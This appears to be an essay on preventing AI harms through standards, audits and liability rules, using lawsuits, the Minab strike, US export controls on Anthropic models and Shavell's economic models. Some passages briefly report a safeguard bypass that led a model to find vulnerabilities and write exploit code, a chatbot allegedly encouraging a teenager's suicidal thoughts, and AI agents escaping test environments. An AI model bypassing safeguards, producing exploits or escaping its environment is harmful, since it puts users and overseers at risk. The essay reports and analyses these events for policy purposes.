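# Standards, audits and liability: which should prevent which AI harms

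## The range of AI harms and the three instruments

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen job applicants, steer cars, hold conversations and help armed forces choose targets, and each of these uses can injure or wrong people. The three main instruments for preventing such harms are technical standards, independent audits and liability rules. Standards set out in advance how companies should build and test a system. Audits check whether a system meets such criteria. Liability rules make someone pay after harm has happened. No single regulator oversees all these harms, since most agencies cover one sector or one kind of wrong, so nearly every use of AI requires a new choice among the instruments.

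Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm for screening job applications discriminated against him on those grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

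In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Tesla's appeal was still open in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

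The parents of a sixteen-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on AI legislation, describes this and similar suits, in which families allege that chatbots discouraged teenagers from seeking help from parents or professionals.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. US forces were choosing targets in the campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for combining intelligence data. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven could generate and rank target lists with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Whether the software contributed to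 this strike remains in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the error to people working with outdated information. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a later Bloomberg account that an unpublished Pentagon inquiry lists both outdated intelligence and heavy reliance on AI among the failures.

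Ranking these cases by number of deaths would leave out harms that are modest for each person but can be very large in total. A rejected applicant loses one chance at a job, but more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company told the court that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants.

The cases also differ in how easily people can see the injury and AI's part in it. Both were plain after the Florida crash. At Minab the deaths were plain, but the software's part is still contested. A rejected applicant may see neither. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, points out that victims of discrimination by AI often cannot prove that a system harmed them, or even recognise it. A chatbot's part in harming a teenager is hard to establish because many other things affect a teenager's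 mental health, and the company often holds the only record of how the teenager used the product.

Whether a rule set in advance is worth its cost depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed and whether the victims can sue. An employer can reconsider an applicant, and a court can award lost wages, but neither can restore the lost years, and a death can't be reversed at all. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon had an ordinary injury claim against a solvent company. Job applicants can sue under civil-rights law if they find out that they were discriminated against. The families in Minab are the least able to sue, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime.

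### Six categories, and what they leave out

State lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls all of this "AI legislation" even where two laws have nothing in common, and they sort the harms into six categories:

- misinformation and disinformation, such as fabricated images of a candidate before an election;
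- bias in automated decision systems, for instance in hiring, lending or criminal sentencing;
- privacy and surveillance harms, as when the company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet for face recognition;
- economic harms and inequality from automation, above all the loss of jobs;
- security threats, from phishing emails to autonomous weapons and help with making biological ones;
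- psychological harms, especially to children and adolescents.

The categories overlap, as Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge. A shop that uses AI to set a different price for each customer may invade privacy to do so, raise what people pay, and charge members of one race more than another, so a single practice can fall into three categories. Curl and Rozenshtein deliberately leave out environmental damage and copyright disputes because these arise from making AI systems, and their subject is harm from using them.

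They also have no heading for accidents, a more awkward gap. The Florida crash involved no bias, attacker or invasion of privacy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks by cause instead: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Over 30 countries and international organisations support the report with expert advisers. Its malfunctions category includes unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which a system acts outside anyone's control. But this edition covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, so it excludes driver-assistance systems too. It also drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the previous year's edition addressed. A legislator who worked from either list alone would miss harms that people are already suing over.

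### Standards, audits and liability rules

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or manage a product or process. Committees of engineers, companies and other interested parties usually draft standards within standards bodies. Most standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law requires companies to follow them, when a court uses them to judge how careful a company was, or when a law presumes that whoever follows them complies. In the European Union, for example, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that applies one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law.

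An independent audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria by a party that neither built nor operates it. A developer's own staff may use the same methods, such as deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but their work is not an independent audit. The criteria matter as much as the independence, because no auditor can check that a hiring tool is "fair" until someone has chosen a measure of fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research listing at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy together. A standard can specify which one to use; otherwise the auditor or the client chooses.

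A liability rule determines who must pay for a harm after it has happened. Many of the liability rules that matter for AI belong to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Discrimination suits such as Mobley's rest instead on civil-rights statutes.

Standards apply mainly before release, audits before or during use, and liability after harm. Each also has effects at the other stages, as the example of a hiring score shows.

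| | Before release | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Specifies which groups' scores the developer must compare, and how | Specifies how often to repeat the comparison and which records to keep | Gives a court a measure of what careful companies do |
| Independent audit | An outsider makes the comparison on test data | An outsider makes it on real applicants | The audit report becomes evidence for one side or the other |
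| Liability rule | The prospect of damages gives the developer a reason to correct the score | Complaints and early lawsuits make that prospect more concrete | A court orders payment to the applicants |

NTIA expects audits and disclosures to help people trace a harm to its cause and decide whether to sue, and to help companies learn which practices they could defend in court. The Future Society, in its comments on the agency's inquiry, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape liability. NTIA left open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits.

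### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, offer an example that can serve for all three main kinds of liability. A company is testing a powerful AI model, and its researchers prompt the model to write a sophisticated computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm slips through a weakness in the test environment and spreads to millions of computers. Suppose that a firm whose machines it wrecked now sues the company.

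Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The firm must show that the company was careless, that the carelessness caused the damage, and that the damage was foreseeable. To show carelessness, it would look for evidence that other laboratories isolate such tests better. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger, sometimes conclusive, evidence. Compliance is weaker evidence of reasonable care, and a company that met every regulation can still lose unless a legislature has provided otherwise. But if the company's containment was as good as anyone could reasonably ask, the firm bears its own loss.

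Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care, so the firm suing it needs to prove only that the worm came from the company's test and did the damage. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that work on the most capable models could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. They add that judges are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities and typically refuse to apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. That refusal would matter less here, because the model was still in the laboratory.

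Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. If the company in the example had instead released the model to customers, and a criminal had used it to write the same worm because the model lacked effective safeguards, the firm would argue that the model itself was defective. US product liability law mixes strict and negligence-like rules and varies from state to state. If a single item leaves the factory with a flaw, the manufacturer generally pays however careful it was. If the design is at fault, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

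The company could argue that software is not a product. As of 2024, most of the few courts that had considered the point agreed, except where the software was part of a physical object such as a car. The company could also argue that the criminal caused the damage. That defence tends to work when the misuse was unforeseeable, so AI companies that publicly warn about misuse have made it harder to use.

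Liability rules apply after the harm, but companies can anticipate them. Suppose a company faces a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. If it expects to pay in full, the risk costs it $5 million a year on average. It then has a financial reason to buy a containment measure that halves the chance, as long as the measure costs less than $2.5 million a year. Under strict liability, the company has to include every such harm in this calculation. Negligence mainly rewards the precautions that a court would expect. Under either rule, the incentive weakens if victims do not sue or if the damage exceeds what the company owns, and much of the choice between liability and rules set in advance depends on those two conditions.

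Liability puts pressure on companies even without a verdict. Most viable tort claims settle, and the cost and length of litigation are themselves a reason for care. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in a 2023 Arizona crash that involved its Full Self-Driving system (Chen 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Such a settlement costs the company money but sets no precedent for later courts.

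### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is the company that builds an AI system, a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and a user is the person who operates it or talks to it. In Mobley's case, Workday is the developer, the employers that bought the software are deployers, and their recruiters are users. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, builds its GPT models and offers ChatGPT on top of them. The chain can also be longer. Palantir built Maven, Anthropic supplied a model inside it, and the US military used the combination. Curl and Rozenshtein trace seven stages, from chip designers through cloud and data suppliers to end users. They count a bank that uses AI for loan decisions as an end user, where other writers would call it a deployer.

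The injured person may be none of these. The teenager in the suit against OpenAI was a user, but the job applicants, the couple beside the parked Chevrolet and the pupils in Minab never chose the system and signed no contract with anyone who did. Tort law can apply to at least some such cases, because a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.

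When several parties are involved in an AI system, each can blame another for the harm it causes. Workday has argued in court, Bot Mutiny reported, that it only sells the software and made none of the disputed decisions. A common principle in tort law is to put liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but people can disagree about who that is. If a chatbot gives false medical advice and someone follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have asked a doctor. In a submission to NTIA, Anthropic argued that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools, argued in its own submission that its customers decide how to use them and know what they have told the people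 affected. NTIA left the division of responsibility to courts, agencies and legislatures. California has since passed a 2025 law, AB 316, that prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

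## Why no regulatory body covers the whole range

A regulator able to prevent every harm described so far would need authority over employers, carmakers, chatbot companies and armed forces, as well as the staff and evidence to judge all their systems. No such body exists, partly because authority is divided among agencies. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their own products, governments are short of specialists, and a change of political direction can undo a rule before anyone has to comply with it.

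### Sector agencies and general-purpose models

US credit law requires a bank that refuses a loan to give its reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision. The AI model that scores the loan can also summarise a patient's records and talk to a lonely teenager, but credit law doesn't cover those uses. Each regulator oversees the uses in its own field, and none is responsible for the model itself.

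In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the Senate a new agency that would license the development of advanced AI systems. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that such a regulator could duplicate or contradict the many agencies that already have some authority over AI. A medical chatbot, for example, would then answer to both a health regulator and an AI regulator, which could disagree.

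In 2026 the US federal government began to oversee AI models themselves, but only for one kind of danger. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to develop a classified test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Even for this single risk, the order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which must consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials.

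The order does not cover a model just because it ranks job applicants unfairly or encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, no matter how many people use it. The European Union's AI Act covers far more uses but excludes military systems.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

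Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of its security concern in its letter.

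The concern arose because Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

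Nearly all the public evidence in this dispute came from companies. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, judged how serious it was. The government had some evidence of its own, because its testers and the UK AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic before the launch to try to break Fable's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the ban, later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. But the government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

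There was also no agreed scale for how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. If governments adopt such a scale, the companies subject to it will have written it. That is common with technical standards, but a regulator that cannot check the scores has to take them on trust. In 2023, Stanford HAI warned that legislators were relying on the expertise of an industry with its own interests at stake.

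### Licensing without a licensing law

The episode changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved in July. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

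Critics on the left and right call this licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that a programme is not voluntary if the government punishes companies that stay out. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view in June.

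The legal scholar J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the June order invokes no statute authorizing a formal licensing system, and that judges would quickly block any attempt to impose one without that authority. The government used export controls instead, and Anthropic complied while negotiating.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits, and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Anthropic, the target of the ban, also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Their shared complaint seems right. The main purpose of setting rules in advance is to tell companies what they must do. The Commerce Department showed that it could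 act within days, but a company preparing its next model could not find out how to avoid the same treatment.

### Capacity and speed

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the improvisation on a lack of preparation. PYMNTS quotes him as saying there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". Khan is not a neutral source, since he worked for the previous president, but the dates support part of his complaint. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the tests and the framework, and the ban came on the tenth day.

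A proper licensing system would take much longer to set up. It would need an agency, criteria for who must apply, and standards for testing models before release, which Stanford HAI expected to take months if not years. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model within the same three weeks of June 2026.

State legislatures can move quickly. They introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. But passing a law does not put it into practice. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the best-known American attempt to prevent discrimination by AI through rules set in advance. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Curl and Rozenshtein noted in March 2026 that the state had postponed these duties until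 at least June. In May, before the duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. The European Union has also postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

### Political reversal

Colorado's retreat also had political causes. The law firm Pillsbury reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the original law and that the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit. The state rewrote the law before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

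The Justice Department's intervention fits a wider federal retreat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice produces much worse outcomes for a protected group. These rules are important for hiring software because applicants can rarely show that anyone intended an algorithm to discriminate. The order could not repeal the civil-rights statutes, so applicants such as Mobley can still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to investigate or bring the case itself.

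The administration has also tried to remove state AI laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The order also told White House advisers to seek a uniform federal policy from Congress, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

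Federal efforts to block state AI regulation have so far put pressure on states but have not produced a general ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts of the past year was a statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president warned them not to.

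Congress could settle the matter, but its proposals differ widely:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
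- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would affect standards, audits and liability differently. It preserves generally applicable law, which would normally include negligence and product liability, and it leaves states free to regulate deployers and protect minors. A state could therefore lose the power to require audits of developers while its residents kept the right to sue them. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws that protect people better than the federal act would survive. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's text is moving toward floor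 preemption.

### Whether regulation is feasible

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that the four most common proposals would run into problems even if a government had clear authority and stable political support. For each proposal, they ask whether engineers have an agreed way to do what it requires and whether the government has the capacity to carry it out. The Stanford brief is based on this article.

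| Proposal | Duty on companies | Technical difficulty | Difficulty in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about a system | Developers may be unable to produce the information | Agencies must know what to ask for and verify the answers |
| Registration | Give the government information about a model | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Agencies face large volumes, evasion and problems of coordination |
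| Licensing | Obtain permission before developing or operating a model | One standard has to suit every application | Agencies must supervise licence holders, and established companies may gain an advantage |
| Auditing | Submit a system to examination | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent, and good audits are expensive |

Disclosure rules can be hard to follow and enforce, although they look like the cheapest of the four because the company collects the information. A law might require a developer to explain why its model rejected a particular applicant, but researchers do not agree on how to produce or measure such explanations. It might also require the developer to list all the likely effects of a system before anyone has used it. Even when a company can answer, someone has to check that the answer is true. Guha and colleagues note that disclosure may work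 for company shares partly because well-funded shareholders sue over false statements and professional analysts interpret the figures. Job applicants have no comparable funds or analysts.

They also point out that the aims of regulation can conflict. To find out whether a hiring tool treats racial groups differently, an auditor needs to know or estimate the applicants' race, but a strict privacy rule may prevent the company from recording it. If a law demands both privacy and fairness without saying which takes priority, the company or its auditor has to decide.

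Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no US agency was well positioned or resourced to audit AI systems. That now looks slightly too strong, since CAISI tested the safeguards of a leading model in the Fable case. But testing one kind of risk in a few companies' models is a far smaller job than auditing hiring software, where Workday alone has thousands of clients. The four proposals also vary in difficulty, so an agency that cannot run a licensing system may still be able to collect reports.

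### What a weak regulator can contribute

Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new super-agency or rushing into heavy regulation. They recommend that governments begin by closing the gap in information, for example through adverse event reporting, which requires companies to tell an agency when their systems cause harm or behave dangerously. Stanford HAI argues that such reporting, together with government oversight of private auditors, would let officials learn about risks and verify companies' claims without a drastic increase in capacity.

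Courts and auditors also need failure reports from many developers. A judge sees only the cases that people file, most of which settle, and an auditor sees mainly its own clients' systems. An agency that receives reports from every developer can notice when several have had the same failure. A later plaintiff could use those reports to show that the danger was foreseeable, and an auditor could add the failure to its tests.

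American transport safety offers a precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations. Guha and colleagues note that its investigations have still led to thousands of safety rules and improvements.

Incident reporting has to be compulsory to work well, because a company has little reason to volunteer evidence that could be used against it. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and a government able to investigate serious cases.

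The agency must also share what it learns. Under the June order, officials may learn a good deal about the most capable models, but the benchmarking process is classified and the framework had still not been published in October. An injured person's lawyer therefore cannot cite either in court, and an outside auditor cannot test a system against them.

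## When rules set in advance work better than lawsuits

An agency that can enforce only a few rules well has to choose which harms to write them for and which to leave to the courts. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a way to make that choice in the early 1980s. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year, compared the two on four points:

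- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether a company could pay in full for the harm it might cause;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- how much each system costs to run.

Rules set in advance work better than liability when companies could not pay damages or would not be sued. Liability works better when companies know much more than the authorities, because each company can decide which precautions are worth their cost. Liability also usually costs less to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt.

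Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares a tree that might fall on a neighbour's garage with a truck carrying explosives through a tunnel. No authority could know how likely a particular tree is to fall, so the law relies on lawsuits instead of rules about felling trees. Anyone can see that driving explosives through a tunnel is dangerous, and an explosion there could cost far more than the haulier owns, so the law bans those trucks from tunnels in advance.

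### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs c. The chance of an accident is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it. An accident does harm H, the company has assets A, and q is the chance that a court holds the company liable for harm it has caused. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company money only if

c < q × (p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A)

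where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because nobody can collect more than the company owns. This is a yes-or-no version of the calculation in Shavell's model, in which companies choose how much care to take.

A precaution that costs $2 million and cuts the risk of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1% is worth buying, because it prevents $4 million of expected harm. A company that is certain to pay for the full harm will buy it, since it lowers the company's expected liability by $4 million. If courts hold the company liable only 40% of the time, the precaution lowers its expected liability by only $1.6 million. If liability is certain but the company has only $30 million in assets, the reduction is $1.2 million. In both cases the reduction is less than the $2 million cost, so the company does better financially by skipping the precaution.

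Negligence gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens. The precaution therefore saves it the whole expected payment, not just the part saved by having fewer accidents. In the example, p₀ replaces (p₀ − p₁) and the three incentives become $5 million, $2 million and $1.5 million. The company that courts catch 40% of the time is now indifferent between taking the precaution and skipping it, and the one with $30 million still skips it. These figures assume that courts judge care correctly.

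According to Shavell, the chance of liability can be low when a harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only years later, or is spread so thinly that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may face all three obstacles.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose no more than its $100 million. It may therefore train its operators too little, and may build a plant it would not build if it had to bear the whole risk.

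Such companies have little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The company with $30 million in the earlier example expects to lose $1.5 million if it takes no precaution and buys no insurance. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $5 million without the precaution. With the precaution, it would spend $3 million in total, $2 million on the precaution and $1 million on the premium.

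A legislature can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether a company has taken the precaution, it charges $4 million less to one that has, so the company buys the precaution. If the insurer cannot check, every company pays the same premium and loses even the weak financial incentive it had to be careful. Shavell expects insurers to do well with safety devices that they can inspect cheaply and badly with conduct such as staff training. AI safety involves both. An insurer can confirm that a test computer has no internet connection more easily than it can tell how seriously engineers take a warning.

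Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum-asset requirement keeps out companies that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst outcome. A $100 million requirement would exclude the $30 million company even if it took the precaution and its expected harm was $1 million. Lawmakers can extend liability to a parent company or an employer, which helps if that party has money and some control over what happens. They can threaten managers with prison, but criminal punishment is costly to society. They can also require the precaution directly if the regulator knows what to require.

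### What a uniform rule gets wrong

A rule requiring the $2 million precaution would solve the problem for both companies that skipped it. But suppose the same precaution would cost another company $6 million because its system is built differently. The rule would make that company spend $6 million to prevent $4 million of expected harm, a waste of $2 million. Full liability would have avoided the waste, because the company would have compared the two figures and skipped the precaution.

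In Shavell's model, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across companies and has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard it can set requires the level of care that would suit an average company. Less dangerous companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

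Using both regulation and liability reduces this waste. Shavell illustrates this with companies that would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens as the threat of liability weakens.

| Company's assets and chance of being sued | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard if used together | Companies that the standard affects |
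|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, the standard can be lower than $86.12 because the more dangerous companies already spend more than it requires for fear of lawsuits. A legislature that expects lawsuits to prevent some of the harm can therefore set a lower standard and spare the safer companies some expense. In the last row, liability is too weak to add any precaution, so prevention depends entirely on the standard.

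Shavell also extends the model to a danger that is common to all companies but that only the regulator understands. If the companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even if liability is perfectly enforced, and a standard can correct this. An agency that collected incident reports from every AI developer could have such knowledge.

### The cost of checking

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) compares the cost of enforcing the same precaution through inspections and through lawsuits. In its example, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts a restaurant's long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, and checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. If an inspector checks every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. If a court checks only after a fire, the average falls to $5, because restaurants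 install sprinklers to avoid paying damages and only 1% of them have a fire.

The sprinklers cost $2,000 and prevent $3,000 of expected harm, so inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if each check costs less than $1,000. Under negligence, a check could cost up to $100,000 and still be worthwhile. Random inspections narrow this gap but don't close it, because inspectors still have to visit restaurants that comply. Courts can therefore afford to examine conduct in much more detail than inspectors can.

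Shavell deliberately leaves out weak lawsuits and companies that cannot pay, and assumes that a check costs the same before and after an accident. With AI, checking after an accident may be much harder. If a company kept no record of what its chatbot told a user, a court can't reconstruct the conversation. A rule requiring companies to keep records is cheap to enforce by comparison and makes lawsuits work better.

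### When nobody knows what a court will require

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a reason to combine safety rules with liability even if every victim sues and every company can pay. The reason is that a company often can't tell how much care a court will later call reasonable.

Under negligence, extra care makes an accident less likely and makes a court less likely to find the company careless if one happens. If the company has only a vague idea of how much care the court will require, a little more care barely changes its chance of winning, and since it might win anyway, it takes too little. If it knows the requirement almost exactly, a small extra effort makes it nearly safe from liability, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. In their working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering, then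 a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty.

A minimum standard helps in the uncertain case. The company knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so in the model it takes more care than the minimum requires. The best minimum is therefore lower than the level of care society wants. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later pointed out that this argument needs one more mild assumption. In the model, a minimum standard also makes companies that are already too careful even more so.

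AI developers are more like the genetic engineers than the drivers, since courts have not even settled whether software counts as a product. But in the model, companies know the minimum exactly and the state enforces it reliably. An unpublished framework or a classified threshold meets neither condition, and it leaves companies unsure what the minimum is as well as how a court would decide.

Shavell (2012) thinks a company that has met the standard should still be liable, because courts can examine aspects of its conduct that no regulator could afford to check. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that compliance should sometimes reduce the penalty or rule out liability. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a mistaken judgment can discourage companies from starting businesses that would benefit society more than they benefit their owners.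 This is the economic case for a safe harbour, which protects companies from some liability if they meet set conditions. It depends on having a standard good enough to replace a court's judgment, and for most AI harms there isn't one yet.

### Adding an audit

A standard has little effect if nobody checks compliance. Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of discovering that a company skipped the $2 million precaution, and the penalty is $10 million. Skipping it costs the company $3 million on average, so it complies. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected penalty is $1 million and the company skips the precaution.

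A larger fine can make up for a weak audit, but only up to the value of the company's assets, which also limits what it can pay in a lawsuit. Audits still suit companies with little money better than lawsuits do, because the 30% chance of detection is six times the 5% chance of an accident. A fine of about $7 million is therefore enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

The auditor's mistakes also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a careful company still has a 10% chance of failing the audit, being careful lowers its risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. The incentive drops from $3 million to $2 million, which just matches the cost of the precaution. Such mistakes are likely if nobody has specified what the auditor should look for.

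A weak audit and a weak liability rule can also be enough together when neither is enough alone. The 10% audit is worth $1 million to a careful company and a 40% chance of liability is worth $1.6 million, so the combined incentive of $2.6 million covers the cost of the precaution. Combining the two can also make companies spend too much. Under full liability, a company has a $4 million incentive and would sensibly decline a precaution that costs $6 million. Adding a $3 million expected penalty raises the incentive to $7 million, so the company buys the precaution even though it is wasteful.

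### Kaminski's objections

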